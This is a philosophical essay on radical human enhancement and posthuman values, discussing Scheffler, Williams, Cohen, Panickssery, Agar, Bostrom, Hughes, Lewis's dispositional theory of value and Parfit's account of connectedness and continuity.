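Mortality is a hard case because many people count it among the bad parts of being human, while Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our values depend on it. How a father spends his children's early years matters partly because he has few years and cannot have these again. Courage also seems to require having something to lose. If Scheffler is right, an immortal would not simply have more of what we value. He concludes that we should embrace our mortality. In an exchange that Blackford describes, the philosopher Niko Kolodny considers a more modest claim, that an endless life would not be a human life or one full of human values. Kolodny asks why we should not prefer the endless life anyway, and "chafe at being confined to the merely human". He appears to concede that nobody could choose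 such a life on the basis of our present values. Blackford thinks this concedes too much, because it may already be in our nature to want vastly longer lives, if not immortality.

Blackford's qualification matters because Scheffler's argument is much stronger against immortality than against long life. A posthuman who lived for a thousand years would still die, and would still have to decide what to do first. Even if she had time for six careers, she could not postpone time with her four-year-old daughter until after the first one. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, draws a similar distinction among Agar's own examples. Davies thinks radical cognitive enhancement might well endanger our relationships with the people we love, but radical anti-ageing treatment would not affect our core motivations in the same way.

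### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams offers a different reason to side with humanity that does not depend on any list of human goods. He argues in *The Human Prejudice* that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. They are important to us, and this is enough to act on. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

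Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams replies that the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they could not just say "he's black", so they made up further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of black people. "It's a human being" seems to need no such support. Williams also doubts that anyone could live by the impartial concern the critics recommend. He thinks that if we felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as our own, we would want to destroy the planet to make it stop.

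Williams imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies. He does not discuss posthumans, but these aliens could easily be posthumans. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate on principle, because they accept the aliens' moral arguments. But the aliens might then conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators would have to wonder whether their wish to survive was just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

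The story gives us a reason not to hand the world over to wiser beings merely because they are wiser, but much less reason to refuse to change ourselves. For example, a woman who develops a drug that lets her friends live to 300 changes them without handing the world over to the aliens.

Philosophers also dispute whether loyalty needs a further justification. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* that the burning building shows that we care about the people inside, not that belonging to the same species is valuable. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that justified partiality depends on a shared history and on the good that came of it. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but it was an evil one and gives him no reason to favour them. A perfect copy of your wife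 would have all her good qualities but no history with you. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams without adding Hurka's condition, including against Savulescu's complaint that species membership is arbitrary. Family membership is also arbitrary, in that nobody earns it, but most people think it can still give them reasons.

Hurka's account helps to separate loyalty to humans from racism, but it isn't limited to our species. Posthuman descendants would have the same ancestors, wars and hospitals in their past as we do. If a good shared history justifies partiality, we might owe them some too.

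### Keeping what is already valuable

Someone might also want to keep humans as they are because they are already valuable, even if we could replace them with something more valuable. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things in such cases, though this report has already covered Nebel's doubts about making this a general rule. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) discusses two reasons Cohen has for applying the bias to human nature. One is that humans are valuable as the particular creatures they are, as Michelangelo's *David* is valuable as that particular statue. The other is that "they are us", so we have a personal tie to them, like a bride's to her own wedding dress.

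Cohen applies this even to our faults. Even if genetic manipulation could remove faults such as envy, he would not want to remove all of our bad features, because they are part of the package we cherish. He also describes a man who has been replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of the man is already artificial, and Cohen finds the scene ghastly.

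This view has an advantage over the usual defences of human nature because it does not have to explain why the results of blind evolution should be especially good. If we had evolved differently, we would have had reason to keep that nature instead. But Cohen allows that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, and that justice always overrides it. Pugh and colleagues add that enhancement can itself conserve things. They imagine a man called Charles whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. After therapy fails, he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up a feature of himself to keep his marriage, and a conservative could approve. Drugs that prevent the normal loss of memory and hearing in old age would also preserve what we already have. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that we may need biomedical enhancement to maintain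 our present balance of values. If machines outdid us at all skilled work, people who valued doing such work might have to enhance themselves to keep a role in it.

Cohen's distinction between changing a thing and replacing it is more useful than his example of envy. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has gained plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, but that a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would damage it. This would be true even if the tower were built very slowly and the electricity installed in a week. They call a change "organic" if it respects what is already valuable, and they admit the idea is hard to make precise. Still, it is a better test for radical enhancement than Agar's species boundary, because it directs attention to what a change would break.

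Cohen's second reason also weakens with time. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley argues that we have reason to preserve things because people form attachments to them that are painful to sever. On that account, we have a reason to keep human life going for those who are attached to it, but people who grew up with posthumans might be just as attached to them. Still, the conservative attitude can extend to future generations. In his Oxford lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), Scheffler argues that our wish to sustain what we value gives us strong reason to care whether our successors survive and flourish.

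### Descendants and replacements

Nina Panickssery makes a more personal argument in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), where she opposes those who would welcome replacing humanity with better artificial minds. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask her to accept the same exchange for the whole species. She does not claim that flesh is necessary for moral value, and agrees that such a claim would be hard to justify.

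Panickssery accepts very great change if it happens in the right way. She says chimpanzees had no cause to complain about evolving into humans, because each generation came from the one before. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The llamas might be the better animals, but the chimps would have been replaced. She might even accept editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. Her argument is therefore a reason to have descendants, who need not stay human. It depends on the claim that gradual change keeps a lineage intact, which the fourth view develops.

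One reader objected that humans also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, which decent people try hard to suppress. This shows that being innate does not make a preference good. But we suppress the urge to hurt people because it conflicts with other things we care about, and Panickssery's preference for her family mostly doesn't, unless protecting human descendants meant mistreating artificial minds that could suffer. A better objection is that human love does not follow biology very closely. Adoptive parents do not love their children as substitutes for biological ones, and people might come to love an artificial mind they had brought up. The llamas are objectionable largely because they sterilised the chimps without their consent.

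Panickssery also recognises that other people need not share her preference. She says it would be odd to tell them to prefer her family to their own. She expects most people to share her wish that their own descendants exist, and hopes to work with them on that basis. All the arguments from attachment seem best understood this way. They show that someone can reasonably refuse to be replaced or to change, even for the sake of something better, but not that a person without the attachment is making a mistake.

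### The 2007 exchange

Agar himself once claimed little more than this. In 2007 he reviewed the literature on transhumanism for the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. He distinguished universal values, such as respect for the moral status of persons, from local ones, such as the value people place on being human. James Hughes and Nick Bostrom responded in letters published as *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007). Hughes largely agreed with Agar, and asked that people respect each other's choice to value humanness or not. But he thought posthumans should not be free to remove all fellow-feeling for others, so their makers would have to preserve the capacity for solidarity.

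Agar argued that a posthuman's superior intellect gives us no reason to adopt its values, just as a dog's superior nose gives us no reason to adopt a dog's. Bostrom accepted that we need not defer to posthumans, but claimed that some values we already hold can be fully realised only with posthuman capacities. For instance, we want to avoid cancer, and we still want this after seventy. He estimated that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, people would live for about a thousand years.

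Bostrom supported his claim with Lewis's theory that our values are what we would want to want if we were fully acquainted with them. Agar replied that Lewis meant the values we have now, not those we might acquire after a lobotomy, heroin addiction or radical enhancement. For example, a drunk woman who wants to drive home would change her mind if she vividly imagined the dangers. It makes no difference that a perfect being could drive safely while drunk, because she can't. Similarly, Agar thought, the pleasure posthumans take in their symphonies doesn't affect what music is valuable for us. He compared Bostrom to someone buying a house without seeing it. The comparison suits the symphonies better than health, since a person needs no new tastes to want to be free of cancer at 200.

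In his reply, Agar said that trying to become posthuman was neither immoral nor irrational in itself. He denied only that anyone was obliged to try. Three years later, he published *Humanity's End*, subtitled *Why We Should Reject Radical Enhancement*. The value people place on being human supports the earlier claim well. To argue that everyone should reject radical enhancement, Agar needs to appeal to the danger that posthumans would pose to those who stayed human. He had already raised this danger in 2007, when he warned against relying on Hughes's ideal of solidarity. He wrote that a piece of paper with your name on it should be enough to protect a pile of money on a street corner, but people still use banks.

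### Hughes's division between machines and enhanced humans

Nineteen years after that exchange, Hughes accepted much of this warning in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). He now thinks that Agar's argument is strong against creating completely alien machine minds but weak against enhancing humans gradually and democratically. He argues that nothing obliges us to create beings that will replace, absorb or govern us, and that a power we could not understand would rule us even if it were benevolent. He therefore wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which democratic states would examine the values and behaviour of artificial minds and extend legal status to them as they earned trust.

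Hughes thinks there is no sharp boundary to defend between enhanced humans and other people. People have already adopted fire, eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and statins without becoming a new species. He describes a woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves.

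Agar could agree with nearly all of this. Eyeglasses and statins keep people within the human range, and the woman's treatments probably do too, so they are all moderate enhancements at most. Hughes needs an example of someone far outside that range who still belongs among us. The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't prove that there is no important difference. Children become adults gradually, but the difference between them is still a good reason not to let six-year-olds sign mortgages.

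Hughes has a principle that could justify treating the two cases differently. He would admit to the moral community beings prepared to live with us in rough equality and under moral codes that both sides can understand. This is more than a preference for slow change. If a company sold a treatment that made its customers' reasoning incomprehensible to their families overnight, Hughes's reasons for caution would apply to those customers, even though they were born human. A machine mind that had developed over fifty years in ordinary households, and could explain itself to its neighbours, might deserve admission. Hughes would probably accept both results, since he says that it should be possible for machines to gain legal personhood.

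But the same principle also casts doubt on his confidence in gradual enhancement. If some families enhanced themselves a little in each generation, their descendants might eventually become as incomprehensible to unenhanced people as the company's customers. Going slowly would give everyone time to notice the gap and to regulate the technology or share it more widely. If people didn't use that time, the gap could still grow large, and those who stayed human could face the outcome that Agar feared. Hughes relies on democracies to distribute enhancement fairly, but his own article gives reason to doubt that they will. He writes that billionaires are already dangerous posthumans, with superhuman powers of surveillance and political influence, who see their interests as separate from everyone else's. These billionaires are biologically human, and they acquired those powers within democracies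 that were supposed to restrain them.

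## The view that posthuman values may already be ours

*Transhumanist Values* argues that people could pursue posthuman goods without giving up their own values, because some of those goods may already be among their values. Agar attacked Bostrom's argument four years later, comparing him to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

Enthusiasts for a posthuman future need a view like this, because without it, it is hard to see why anyone should care about goods that no human can picture. Some appeal to a purpose higher than human wishes. Ted Chu, whom Blackford discusses, thinks that humanity's task is to advance the evolution of the cosmos by creating new kinds of beings, and that liberty and happiness are worth pursuing only so far as they serve this task. Blackford asks why we should adopt such a goal unless it contributes, at least indirectly, to something we already value, and he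 finds no convincing answer in Chu's book. Bostrom can answer the question because he starts from what people are already disposed to value.

### Values we do not know we have

Bostrom relies on David Lewis's theory that your values are whatever you would want to want if you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A smoker may crave a cigarette but wish that he didn't, so smoking is not one of his values. Someone else may find exercise dull but wish that she enjoyed it, so exercise may well be one of her values. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) explains that Lewis meant imaginative acquaintance, which you get by picturing the thing as fully as you can.

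It follows that people can be ignorant of their own values. You might not want something, or even want to want it, only because you do not know what it is like or have not thought about it clearly. Bostrom suggests that some posthuman goods are like this. We may lack the senses or the brainpower to appreciate them, just as we cannot visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions or read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. But if we would want to want these goods once we were acquainted with them, our present dispositions already make them values for us. Posthuman values, he writes, "can be our current values", though we have not yet clearly understood them. He concludes that transhumanists need not favour posthumans over humans and can favour humans by helping them realise their ideals, some of which may lie beyond the reach of human biology.

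The argument is easiest to make about a smoker who wants to quit. Bostrom points out that many people fail even at "simple" goals such as giving up smoking, and that posthumans might be able to shape their characters to fit their ideals. The smoker already wishes he had different desires, and he can see the appeal of greater self-control without any new sense. Bostrom adds that nobody could break any habit easily and also have habits that are hard to break, so even posthumans would have to choose which habits to make durable. The argument is more ambitious, and more open to doubt, when it concerns goods that humans cannot yet appreciate.

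### A fugue in a hundred voices

Suppose Anna sings in an amateur choir and loves Bach's fugues, in which several melodies play at once and fit together. With practice, she has learned to follow three or four melodies at a time. Now suppose posthuman composers write fugues in a hundred voices. Their audiences can hear each voice and how it relates to the others, but Anna would hear only a roar.

Anna does not want to hear the posthuman fugue, and she does not want to want to. But much of what she loves in Bach is how independent melodies turn out to belong together, and the fugue has far more of this. If she could hear it as its audience does, she would probably want to be someone who listens to such music. On Lewis's theory, the fugue would then be one of her values today. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, repeats Agar's simpler example of someone who does not know Bach's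 Mass in B Minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it. He could get to know it in some hours of listening, but Anna would need a different brain to hear the fugue as its audience does.

Suppose that the same posthumans also love a steady radio hum, which has no structure to follow. An engineer wired their ancestors to feel bliss whenever they received it, and the posthumans inherited the wiring. Anna could know exactly what this bliss was like and still not want to want it, just as a former heroin addict can remember the drug vividly and be glad that the craving has gone. The theory therefore doesn't turn everything that posthumans enjoy into a human value. It can distinguish the fugue from the hum based on what Anna cares about now.

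This answers part of an objection that Vaccari takes from Agar. Posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell might treasure the scent of dog excrement, but that seems no reason to count it among our values or to alter our children to love it. Vaccari's summary of Lewis's theory omits the part that matters here, which is wanting to want something. You could learn exactly how the scent strikes a dog, and understand why dogs linger over it, without wanting to share their liking for it.

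Agar's more general complaint, which Vaccari also reports, is that the theory can take values away as well as add them. Anna might stop loving her choir if she were fully acquainted with how it sounds to someone who hears every flat note. A follower of Lewis would then have to say that the choir was never really one of her values, which is harder to accept than the claim that she has a value she did not know about. This complaint also weakens Bostrom's assurance that we need not give up our current values, because he means the values we would have under ideal conditions, which may not include everything people now love.

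### Whose dispositions the test consults

The example assumed that Anna could hear the fugue as posthumans do. She cannot do so with her present brain, and she cannot imagine it either, because imagining a hundred voices takes much the same powers as hearing them. Someone would have to enlarge her mind before she could take the test, and it would then be unclear whose dispositions the test revealed.

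A window is fragile even if nobody ever hits it, because its fragility depends on what the glass is like now. Sand is not fragile, although it would shatter under a hammer if someone first melted it and made it into a window. Similarly, if engineers had to rebuild Anna's mind before she could get to know the fugue, her love of it might result from the rebuilding, in which case we would learn nothing from it about the woman who sings in the choir now.

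Bostrom's argument about personal identity is helpful here. He compares the doubt that anyone could survive becoming posthuman to an old doubt about heaven. Purified souls might differ too much from the people who died to be the same persons. He replies that people can gain much intelligence, memory and emotional sensitivity without ceasing to exist, and that gaining capacities threatens identity less than losing them, as happens in brain damage. Similarly, if the enhanced Anna kept her memories and attachments, and loved the fugue for the reasons she had always loved Bach, it would be reasonable to treat her verdict as Anna's.

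This reply works only for goods that extend something a person already cares about. If a good is unconnected with any present concern, the verdict on it depends almost entirely on what the engineers add. Bostrom says that chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and that we may be equally unable to understand posthuman concerns. But it would be odd to say that philosophy has been a value for chimpanzees all along. A chimpanzee that could follow Plato would need language and a great deal else, and hardly any of its love or dislike of Plato would come from the original animal. If posthumans differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees, the claim that their values are already ours is doubtful for the same reason.

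In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related difficulties for full-information theories of well-being, which hold, roughly, that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant about the lives open to you. Sobel argued that knowing what one life is like can prevent you from knowing what another is like. For example, an adviser who had already tried many other lives could not experience the life of an Amish woman who has no idea how other people live, because that ignorance is part of what the woman's life is like. We might give the adviser each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and restore all the memories at the end. But the adviser's judgment of those lives might then depend on the character she had at the end.

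Rosati argued that nobody could have all the traits needed to appreciate every kind of life. People's temperaments shape what they take from experience, so a timid sailor and a bold one learn different things from the same storm. She also asked why a well-informed adviser's wishes should have authority over you if the adviser had become so unlike you that you could not recognise her point of view as your own.

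The order of experiences may matter too. If Anna sang in choirs for fifty years and then received new ears, the posthuman fugue might seem to fulfil something she had always wanted from music. If she had begun with a century of hundred-voice fugues, the choir might seem trivial to her, and she might never discover what it could have meant to her. Two versions of Anna could have the same experiences in different orders and give opposite advice, and neither order is more correct than the other.

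Lewis's definition avoids some of these difficulties because it applies to one thing at a time. Anna does not need to know every possible life to discover whether the fugue is a value for her. But to decide whether to become posthuman, she has to compare the fugue with everything she might lose, and the difficulties return. Even if Bostrom is right that the fugue is a value for her, she may have more reason to keep the choir.

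### Whether everyone would agree

Bostrom defines what is a value "for you" but draws a conclusion about "our" values. According to Nolan, Lewis's answer to who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If everyone would want to want something under ideal conditions, a person who calls it valuable can speak for everyone. If people would differ, "we" covers fewer of them, and in the extreme case only the speaker.

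Freedom from painful disease would probably pass the test for nearly everybody, at any age. The fugue might pass for Anna but not for her brother, who has never cared for music. Vaccari quotes the philosopher Russell Powell, who thinks it absurd to expect near-consensus about complex traits such as aesthetic taste, sexual attractiveness and moral virtue. Better acquaintance would presumably remove some of this disagreement, but nobody has shown that it would remove all of it. Bostrom's conclusion is safer as separate claims about particular people and goods than as a single claim about humanity.

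One person's values can also conflict. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are "diverse and incommensurable and in conflict", so much so that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. Suppose that Anna, with her enlarged mind, could no longer take an interest in her husband's conversation. She might value both the fugue and her marriage, and she would have to betray one for the other. Someone could therefore have to abandon human values to explore posthuman ones, even though Bostrom is right that exploring posthuman values does not *entail* abandoning human ones.

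A theory that bases values on human dispositions also seems to make values too easy to manufacture. If a government altered every embryo so that the next generation, even when fully informed and thinking clearly, would want to want to obey it, obedience would seem to have become a value. A follower of Lewis can reply that the definition refers to our dispositions as they actually are. When we call something valuable, we mean that we would value it under ideal conditions, and altering later generations does not make it true that we would value servile obedience under those conditions. Likewise, nobody can turn a posthuman good into one of our values by altering us until we like it. Bostrom's argument is consistent with this restriction, since he claims only that some posthuman goods are values for us because of our current dispositions.

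The restriction gives only limited reassurance. The altered people could use the same definition, with "we" and "actually" referring to themselves, and truthfully say that obedience is valuable. Lewis denies that, on his theory, different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that the theory "comes too close for comfort". Posthumans give more cause for discomfort because someone may have chosen their dispositions for them.

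A moral realist would say that the obedient generation is mistaken. Lewis cannot say this, because he held that values could not differ from what we are disposed to value. In her lecture handout *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) doubts that the ordinary concept of value works this way. Someone can care a great deal about spotless surroundings and still doubt that spotlessness is of great value. She thinks Lewis's theory may be easier to defend as a proposal to reform the concept than as an account of what people already mean. If she is right, a posthuman good could pass Lewis's test and still not be valuable in the ordinary sense of the word.

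### Whether an unknown good can be a reason

Vaccari objects instead that a reason has to be intelligible to the person who acts on it. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have good reasons to try it, because it is safe and looks like fun, and because she enjoys taking risks and likes the idea of flying. Vaccari argues that values we cannot yet comprehend give us no such reasons, so Bostrom is asking us "to accept an unknown as a reason". He adds that advice to explore unknown values cannot guide any particular choice. Gills, wings and eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would all take us outside the human range, and he finds no basis in Bostrom's account for preferring one to another.

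Part of this criticism is mistaken. Vaccari treats Bostrom's use of Lewis as an attempt to find absolute values, and he agrees with Agar that Bostrom must show that posthuman experiences are objectively better than human ones. But Lewis calls his own theory subjective, in that it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. On that theory, Bostrom has to show only that particular people would want to want a posthuman good.

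Vaccari's argument is stronger when it concerns reasons for action. A pill can be good for a patient who has never heard of it, but if it is unlabelled, he has no reason to swallow it. Likewise, a posthuman good could be a value for Anna without giving her any reason she could now recognise or act on. Lewis's theory defines what her values are but does not explain how she could discover them.

Bostrom mostly recommends exploration, and a possibility may be enough to justify that. He asks what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive and healthy. They might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached a maturity that we can barely imagine. Because the second outcome is a serious possibility, he thinks we have a reason to develop the means to find out. A prospector also digs without knowing whether there is gold, but he knows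 roughly what gold is worth and what he would lose in a wasted season. If we knew nothing about what posthuman life would be like, and it could contain things as bad as the fugue is good, we would have no more reason to explore it than to stay as we are.

Our ignorance is only partial, though. Anna remembers when she could hear only the top line of a fugue, and her enjoyment grew with each voice she learned to follow. This is fairly good evidence that she would enjoy hearing five voices, weaker evidence about ten, and very weak evidence about a hundred. In a later essay that Vaccari quotes, Bostrom says we can make out some of "the nearer shores of posthumanity". Vaccari's claim that an unknown cannot be a reason is strongest against the more distant possibilities. His complaint about guidance also weakens as the options get closer to what a person already values, because a singer has a reason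 to prefer better hearing to gills.

An oracle could tell Anna that she would want to want the hundred-voice fugue. Svavarsdóttir uses an oracle to distinguish two ways of understanding questions about value. If we ask such questions only to get the right answer, an oracle saves us trouble. But we may ask them in order to go through an exercise of thought and feeling, and then the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you are on the first page of a thriller. Svavarsdóttir advises supporters of dispositional theories to adopt the second understanding, on which knowing that a posthuman good would pass Lewis's test is a poor substitute for being able to take the test. The oracle could still help Anna decide whether to have her hearing enlarged. It would give her a reason to find out about the fugue before she had any reason of her own to love it, just as a friend who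 knows your taste can give you a good reason to read a book.

### Choosing a change that changes the chooser

Anna would have to decide without an oracle. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes this difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Blackford discusses. An experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it gives you knowledge you couldn't get any other way and changes the standards by which you judge it. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that they love their new lives and that you cannot understand until you try it, but they now judge the change by vampires' standards.

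Paul asks whether your present preferences should count or the ones you would have after the change. Anna might be content with her choir if she keeps her present brain and delighted with the fugue if she changes it, so she would approve of either decision afterwards. As Blackford notes, Agar stresses that someone could choose radical enhancement for bad reasons, or against her own values, and still be glad of it later. Being glad later is therefore weak evidence of having chosen well.

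Lewis's theory may not settle Paul's question in favour of the present, even though it relies on the dispositions you have now. It applies those dispositions under conditions of full acquaintance, and you cannot become fully acquainted with a transformative good without undergoing the change, which may alter those dispositions.

Blackford finds it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values. We do not yet have our future values, and he doubts that the idea of values with objective authority over us even makes sense. This position would be very conservative if we wanted our values never to change, but he thinks few people want that. Children generally want to become adults, even if they sense that their priorities will change. Adults train as doctors, join the army and have children, knowing that they will come to care about different things. Societies can be open to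 change as well. Blackford remarks that our ancestors might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it, and that many people today are glad it happened.

Someone can be open to some changes of value without being open to all of them. A woman who accepts that motherhood will make her care less about her career has not accepted that it might make her indifferent to her husband. Blackford himself says that enhancement should not undermine our present social bonds or the empathy that supports them, both of which he assumes everyone values.

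Blackford also thinks that radical enhancement differs from these familiar changes, and he explains how by using the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student *aspires* to become a doctor, because she has seen doctors at work and has a rough idea of what she will come to care about. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is on an *adventure*, with no particular result in mind. For now, radical enhancement can only be an adventure, because nobody has been through it, so nobody can serve as a model or give advice. Blackford adds that it would lack the safety limits of most adventures today. He therefore wants people to approach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, stopping repeatedly to assess the results and decide whether to continue.

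Bostrom and Blackford have different attitudes to the unknown goods, but their practical advice is much the same. Bostrom says that careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable, because we may not know which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up until we understand the options better.

Anna's case shows why small steps would help. A few singers could have treatment that let them hear six voices before anyone tried to hear a hundred. They could tell the others what it was like, and the others could see whether the treated singers still came to rehearsals, remembered birthdays and laughed at the same jokes. The next people to choose would then be in a position more like the medical student's than the traveller's.

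Small steps are less useful when a change cannot be divided. A person who could only keep her present brain or upload completely would have no intermediate stage to examine. Small steps also do not ensure that the same values guide every decision. The singers deciding whether to go from six voices to ten would use the values they had after the first treatment, which might already differ a little from Anna's.

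### From posthuman goods to posthuman successors

Bostrom's argument does refute the inference that posthuman goods have no value for humans merely because humans cannot yet appreciate them. To defend his species-relativism, Agar therefore needs a further reason to think that posthuman experiences would lack value for us. Some goods that extend what people already love, such as longer friendships or richer music, are quite plausibly human values already.

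But the argument is about goods that somebody could enjoy, and we can infer very little from it about the values any particular successor would have. Suppose the hundred-voice fugue really is one of Anna's values. One population of posthumans might fill concert halls to hear it, while another with the same powers of hearing might use them only to track submarines and find music a waste of time. Both would be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, and the argument gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second.

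Even the concert-goers might not share most of Anna's values. They could love the fugue as she would and feel nothing when someone in the audience collapsed in pain. Bostrom says that we may favour posthuman people over human ones in future if the posthumans would lead more worthwhile lives, and that this reason holds whether or not we become posthuman ourselves. On Lewis's theory, though, we judge those lives more worthwhile by our own dispositions, which include concern for people in pain. Some writers propose the rule that successors should inherit what humans would value on reflection. Bostrom's argument doesn't provide such a rule, and a being that nobody had built or brought up to care about human ideals could be fully able to realise them without wanting to.

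## The view that values can continue through a chain of changes

On this view, a lineage can preserve human values through a long series of small changes, even if its last members have little in common with its first. Most people get their first values from whoever raises them, and change some of them before having children of their own. If posthumans come about gradually, their values could descend from ours in the same way, through many upbringings or redesigns that each change little. We already think of individuals like this, since a woman of eighty may share few opinions with the girl she was at eight and we still consider her the same person.

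### Connectedness and continuity

The usual description of such a chain comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and at another. *Connectedness* consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. It comes in degrees, since you may have thousands of links to yourself yesterday and far fewer to yourself twenty years ago. Parfit calls connectedness "strong" if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

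A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit was strongly connected to himself a day earlier, and that earlier self was strongly connected to himself the day before that, but Parfit remembered few of his experiences from twenty years earlier. Continuity is transitive because joining two chains of strong connections makes a longer chain. Being the same person is also transitive, so Parfit thinks a psychological definition of it has to use continuity. He nevertheless considers connectedness more important.

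Both relations apply to generations if we count shared values instead of memories. Two generations are connected to the extent that they have the same commitments, and continuous if a chain of closely connected generations joins them. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit compared the survival of a person to the survival of a nation. It may be unclear whether a nation survived an event like the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far the continuities of people and government weakened, there is nothing more to find out. Similarly, if we knew which of our commitments a remote generation still held, and how it came to hold them, there might be nothing more to find out about whether our values had survived.

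Parfit recognises that the comparison between lives and lineages has limits. He thinks it may make sense to say that we inherit our parents' commitments, but he notes that most people do not believe their own commitments bind their children. A man can hardly refuse to repay a loan at forty because an earlier self took it out at thirty, but his daughter does not owe the money. Earlier generations therefore seem to have a weaker claim on later ones than a young person has on their own middle-aged self.

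### What is left after fifty steps

Suppose a generation has a hundred equally important commitments. Each later generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's commitments, replaces the rest with new ones, and never regains any that were dropped earlier. If the losses fall evenly on old and new commitments, the share of the original hundred that remains *n* generations later is 0.95ⁿ.

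| Steps after the first generation | Share of its commitments that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 50 | 8% |

Neighbouring generations always share 95 per cent of their commitments, so no one lives through a great upheaval. But the first generation shares less than half of its commitments with its fourteenth successor and about 8 per cent with its fiftieth. Fifty steps would take 1,250 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but only a little over four years for uploads who revised their values once a month.

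It matters that losses are assumed to be spread evenly. If each generation dropped its oldest commitments first, all of the original hundred would be gone after twenty steps, but if each dropped its newest first, 95 of them would last for ever. Neighbouring generations share 95 per cent of their commitments in both lineages, so someone who compared each generation only with the one before could not tell which lineage was losing all its original commitments.

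Counting commitments also hides differences between them. Losing a horror of torture is much worse than losing a taste for formal dinners, though each would count as one commitment out of a hundred. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, in which societies not only acquire and abandon values but also redistribute them among their members. If only monks still valued silence, their society would not have abandoned that value, but a single percentage could not show that it now survived only among monks.

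Even with these refinements, the example leaves it unclear how much descent matters. Suppose the fiftieth generation meets aliens who happen to share ninety of the original hundred commitments. The aliens resemble the first generation far more than its own descendants do. If resemblance is what counts, the aliens have the better claim to have our values.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, defend a theory of this kind about the selves of artificial agents. They think that whether two systems have the same self depends on how similar their present memories, beliefs and goals are and on what these do in each system, regardless of history. If an agent's makers gave it an invented past, that past would be part of its self. Yoshizawa and Kanai do not apply the theory to whole societies, and it would be hard to accept there, because rulers could then rewrite the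 archives and make their people continuous with ancestors who never existed.

The aliens are still a problem for the fourth view. Someone who hopes that friendship will last wants there to be friends in the far future, and may not care much whose descendants they are. If a lineage that keeps 8 per cent of our commitments has preserved our values in a sense that the aliens have not, it must have inherited something besides its ancestry.

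### Why approval of each step is not approval of the whole

Approving each change might seem enough to preserve values through a chain of changes. Panickssery would edit herself into her own remote descendant provided she could endorse each step. A lineage could follow a similar rule, with each generation accepting any successor that shares at least 80 per cent of its commitments.

In the lineage above, every generation accepts the next one and would also accept the three after that. But the first generation rejects its fifth successor, which has only 77 per cent of the first generation's commitments. Each generation applied the rule correctly, but to a slightly different set of values, so approval, like strong connectedness, isn't transitive. Panickssery's condition has the same weakness, because the person who endorses the fiftieth edit judges it by values that the first forty-nine changed.

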